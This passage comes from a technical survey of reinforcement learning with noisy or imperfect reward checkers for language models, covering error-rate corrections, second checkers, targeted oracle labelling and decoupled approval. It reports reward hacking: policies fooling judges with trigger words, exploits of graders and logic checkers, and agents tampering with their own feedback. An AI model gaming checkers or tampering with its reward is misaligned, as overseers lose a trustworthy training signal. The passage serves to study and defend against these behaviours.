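| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
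| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

When label noise substantially reduced performance, the correction recovered between a quarter and a half of the loss. It strengthens the training signal but can't restore the information that flipped labels destroyed.

With real reward models, the researchers first estimated the error rates on about 1,500 held-out questions, half of them with deliberately spoiled answers. The correction then added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO, and 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming problems. Some of this gain may be chance. By the researchers' algebra, correcting the labels should make no difference in standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, yet in one comparison it lowered the score by 3.7 points. Error rates measured on spoiled answers may also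 differ from the rates on the policy's own mistakes.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. The backward correction adjusts the label as above, which requires both error rates. It becomes unstable when J is small because it divides by J. The forward correction reweights the terms of the update so that the expected update points in the same direction as it would with correct labels. It needs only the false-negative rate, which developers can estimate during training by rechecking rejected answers, as described earlier.

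Gupta and Joshi report that when the rule rejected certain answer formats, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With the errors of real checkers, the correction improved on the plain rule by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Leaving the noise uncorrected also harmed abilities outside the training task. One Llama model's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

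### Why the correction fails on wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction, using the true error rates, on mathematics questions where half the answers in the key were the model's own mistakes. Neither this correction nor any of the four other modified algorithms they tried beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with a clean key. On the database questions with human annotation errors, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on repaired data. One model with 120 billion parameters did significantly worse with the correction than without it.

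One pair of rates can't correct every question, because J varies between questions. It is close to 1 where the key is right and, as explained earlier, negative where the key is wrong. Dividing every label by the average J therefore leaves the questions with wrong keys pushing the policy in the wrong direction. Correcting each question separately would require knowing which keys are wrong, and a developer who knew that could fix the keys instead.

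An overall error rate also doesn't account for which answers the policy can produce. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label influences training only if the current policy can produce an answer that matches it. Two answer keys with the same number of wrong answers can therefore harm training by very different amounts.

### Rechecking what the rule rejects

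A developer can also improve the rule itself. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a second checker to a rule that matches mathematics answers. This checker, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, is run only on the answers that the rule rejects, and can accept them instead.

Most of its training examples came from the audit of 226,000 rejected answers mentioned earlier. Two larger models had to agree that a rejected answer was right, and a manual check of 200 such verdicts found one mistake. The most common cause of a wrong rejection was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key.

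These rejections do the most harm at the start of training. The matcher found no correct attempt on about 50% of the questions, while the larger models found none on only 35%. On the roughly 15% that make up the difference, the policy had succeeded at least once but learned nothing, because every advantage was zero.

Xu and colleagues trained two models with and without the second checker:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, matcher only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, matcher only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
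|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

The checker lengthened training by only 6%. But nearly all of the first model's average gain, and more than half of the second's, came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to check. The matcher was also known to reject correct answers to the training questions, so the benefit may be smaller on an ordinary question set. On the other hand, the matcher graded the other three tests and may have missed correct answers there too.

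Training only on questions with easily checked answers may not be a good way to avoid label bias. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, it averaged 49.2%, which was lower than when they trained it on harder-to-check questions labelled by the matcher alone. This comparison is only suggestive because the two question sets differ in other ways.

A second checker that is run only on rejections can't remove false positives, and it may add some. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported. Still, accepting more honest successes can keep a shortcut from spreading. In the imitation example, recovering 18 of the 22 rejected successes without accepting any more failures would be enough.

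### Why a more accurate checker may add little

Gupta and Joshi describe a checker, xVerify, that is far more accurate than the Hugging Face matcher on fixed sets of answers. But using it as a training reward improved the result by only 0.8 points.

One likely reason is that the policy adapts to the stricter rule. In the same study, policies trained with the matcher learned to put their answers in the box it looks for. The two checkers then agreed on many answers they used to label differently. Group-based training also reduces the difference, because the policy learns nothing from a question when a checker correctly accepts all eight attempts at it.

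Accuracy on fixed answers also doesn't measure how easily a policy can fool a checker. Gupta and Joshi fine-tuned a judge to reject the words and symbols that had fooled it. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But a new search found other triggers that the fine-tuned judge accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a stronger policy might find them too.

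Some exploits need a different test rather than a better judge. For example, one logic checker accepted a list of labels instead of a general rule. Checking each answer on a second, structurally identical problem kept the measured reward close to the true reward throughout training.

For agents that use tools, much of the repair is done in the surrounding software. In one set of tasks in the survey, making the graders harder to manipulate cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. In another, an automatic procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. Most of this evidence comes from testing agents that had already been trained, so it is less clear what an agent would learn from training with the repaired graders.

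### Buying true labels where they matter most

Where it is impractical to label every task with an oracle, it may still be practical to label some. As described earlier, an agent that would otherwise plateau can keep improving, though with a delay, if an oracle replaces the faulty rule at fixed intervals. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how to choose which tasks the oracle should label.

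In one experiment, three Qwen3 models were trained on competition mathematics, with the majority answer to each question as its pseudo-label. Accuracy rose at first, then fell quickly after the share of correct pseudo-labels had begun to decline. Using the true answers to exclude questions with wrong pseudo-labels kept training stable, much as removing false positives did in the earlier arithmetic experiments with majority voting.

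To decide which wrong labels matter most, they compute every attempt's advantage twice, once with the true answer and once with the pseudo-label. The Corrective Advantage Gap is the square root of the summed squared differences. For a group of eight attempts, it works out as follows:

| The eight attempts | Gap | Effect of buying the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Six agree on the right answer | 0 | None |
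| Six agree on a wrong answer, none is right | 2.83 | Stops a harmful update |
| Six agree on a wrong answer, two are right | 5.66 | Reverses a harmful update |

In the last row, the pseudo-label gives the six wrong attempts +0.58 each and the two right ones −1.73. The true answer reverses both signs, so using it makes training reinforce the right attempts instead of the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also prove that the larger the gap, the weaker the guarantee on how closely the pseudo-label's update follows the true one.

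Choosing questions at random spends most of the labelling budget on questions whose pseudo-labels are already right. If 40% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, getting correct answers for a random 20% of the questions still leaves 32% of them with wrong labels. Choosing the questions with the most varied answers didn't reliably help either. The most harmful questions can be ones where the policy is confidently wrong, and its answers to those vary little.

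The developer can't compute the gap without the true answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts it. Two small classifiers use information that the attempts already provide, such as the spread of answers, their lengths and the model's internal activations:

1. The first classifier estimates the chance that each pseudo-label is right. The most reliable questions keep their pseudo-labels, and the method multiplies their advantages by that chance.
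2. For the other questions, the second classifier estimates how many attempts outside the majority are right, which determines the gap if the majority is wrong.
3. The oracle labels the questions with the largest expected gaps, up to the budget.
4. The method drops the rest from the update and trains both classifiers on the newly bought answers.

The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests when the budget covered 20% of the questions.

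| Labels used in training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true, chosen by the actual gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% true, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

True labels for randomly chosen questions barely helped, while CARE came within about a point of full labelling on two of the three models. Its choice of questions explains only part of this. CARE did better than selecting by the actual gap, even though it had to estimate the gap, because the other methods kept training on every remaining pseudo-label, right or wrong. On the smallest model, selecting by the actual gap did no better than pseudo-labels alone. The other methods all improved when the researchers trained them only on the true labels.

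CARE performed worse when it picked randomly among the doubtful questions. On the smallest model, CARE matched full labelling with a budget of 40%.

These reductions in labelling work may not carry over to agents. In mathematics, one answer from the oracle is enough to label every attempt at a question. If an agent's task has no reference result, the oracle must judge each episode separately, which may require replaying a long series of actions.

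### Weak evidence as a weight

Sometimes the only extra information comes from a poor checker. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a tool-based checker had a precision of only 25% to 39%. Giving extra votes to the attempts it passed still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding the attempts it did not pass made training worse.

A checker can help a vote pick the right answer even when most of the attempts it passes are wrong. Suppose that 64 attempts get one vote each, and a wrong answer leads the right one by 12 votes to 10. The checker passes three attempts with the right answer, one with the leading wrong answer, and five with other wrong answers, so its precision is 33% (three of nine). If each passed attempt counts as five votes and the rest still count as one, the right answer beats the former leader by 22 to 16.

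On another question, 40 attempts give the right answer, but the checker passes only three, which all give the same wrong answer. With hard filtering, that wrong answer becomes the label. With weighting, the right answer wins 40 to 15. Weighting lets the checker's results change the label when the vote is close, but not when one answer has a large lead.

Filtering can help when its purpose is to remove doubtful labels. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2025) finds that a reward model is more reliable at some scores than at others, and it drops responses whose scores fall in the unreliable range. CARE drops questions with doubtful labels, and it drops all attempts at a question together, which avoids the loophole that Composer found with its broken calls.

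### Using judgments to edit the training data

The harm that unreliable judgments do can depend on how training uses them. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two ways of using such judgments. One small model wrote example answers for a larger model to imitate, then another small model judged which of two answers was better, and both small models made many mistakes.

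The usual second step is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the larger model to make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Iterative label refinement uses the judgments to improve the examples instead:

1. Fine-tune the larger model on the examples.
2. Have it write an alternative to each example.
3. Ask the judge to compare the two, and keep the one it prefers.
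4. Fine-tune a new model on the edited examples, and repeat.

In four experiments on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, the larger model did better than the small model it had imitated. DPO then improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse, while refinement improved it in all four experiments. The result also held when people working under time limits replaced the small models. When the examples and judgments were reliable, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary.

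Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of DPO to its KL penalty. When the penalty was weak, the model learned to produce answers the judge wrongly preferred, and when it was strong, the model stayed too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors in the original examples. Refinement avoids this dilemma because a wrong judgment only puts a worse example into the data, and a later round can replace it.

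Refinement doesn't remove the judge's bias, though. If the judge consistently favors some kind of bad answer, that bias could still build up over more rounds, as in the filtered loops described earlier.

### Keeping an action from influencing its own label

An agent may be able to change its label directly, for instance by editing the program that checks its work. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, prevent training from rewarding this. At each step, the policy picks two actions independently of each other. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor scores the other. Training uses only that score.

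Suppose the agent has two actions, working and tampering, and takes each half the time. Working should score 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the supervisor sends.

| Action | Deserved score | Score in ordinary training | Average score as a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Ordinary training favours tampering by 9 points. With decoupling, the agent tampers during half of the queries about working and half of those about tampering, so both averages rise by 5 and working still scores 1 point higher, which is its true advantage. Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected update is the same as without tampering. In a simulated 3D world where agents could tamper with their feedback, standard agents learned to tamper, while decoupled agents did not and still performed well at the task.

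The proof assumes that tampering shifts the scores of all queries by the same amount. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that rewrites a test so that only its own kind of patch passes. It also doesn't help with a judge that overrates certain answers, because that error comes from the answer being scored, not from what the agent did. The shortcut in the invented example would keep its 80% acceptance rate.

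The method also needs a supervisor who can judge the long-term merit of an action that the agent hasn't taken. A test suite can't do that without running the action, so a developer would have to try each queried action in a separate copy of the environment. For a coding agent, running the final tests from a clean copy that the agent can't edit is often easier.

### Matching the method to the error

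Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy in their survey against only one kind of error. Just seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. The methods above show the same pattern:

| Method | Errors in the tests | Known weakness or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correction by error rates | Random flips, rejected formats, real reward models | Fails on wrong keys that match the model's mistakes; untested on exploitable errors |
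| Second checker for rejections | Natural false negatives in mathematics | Can't remove false positives |
| Judge retrained on known triggers | Words and symbols that had fooled it | A new search finds new triggers |
| Targeted true labels | Wrong majority votes | Tests cover mathematics and logic puzzles, not long episodes |
| Extra votes from a weak checker | Wrong majority votes | Relies on the checker favouring right answers |
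| Iterative label refinement | Mistakes of small models and hurried people | Keeps the judge's consistent preferences |
| Decoupled approval | Tampering that shifts all scores equally | Doesn't cover errors tied to the answer itself |
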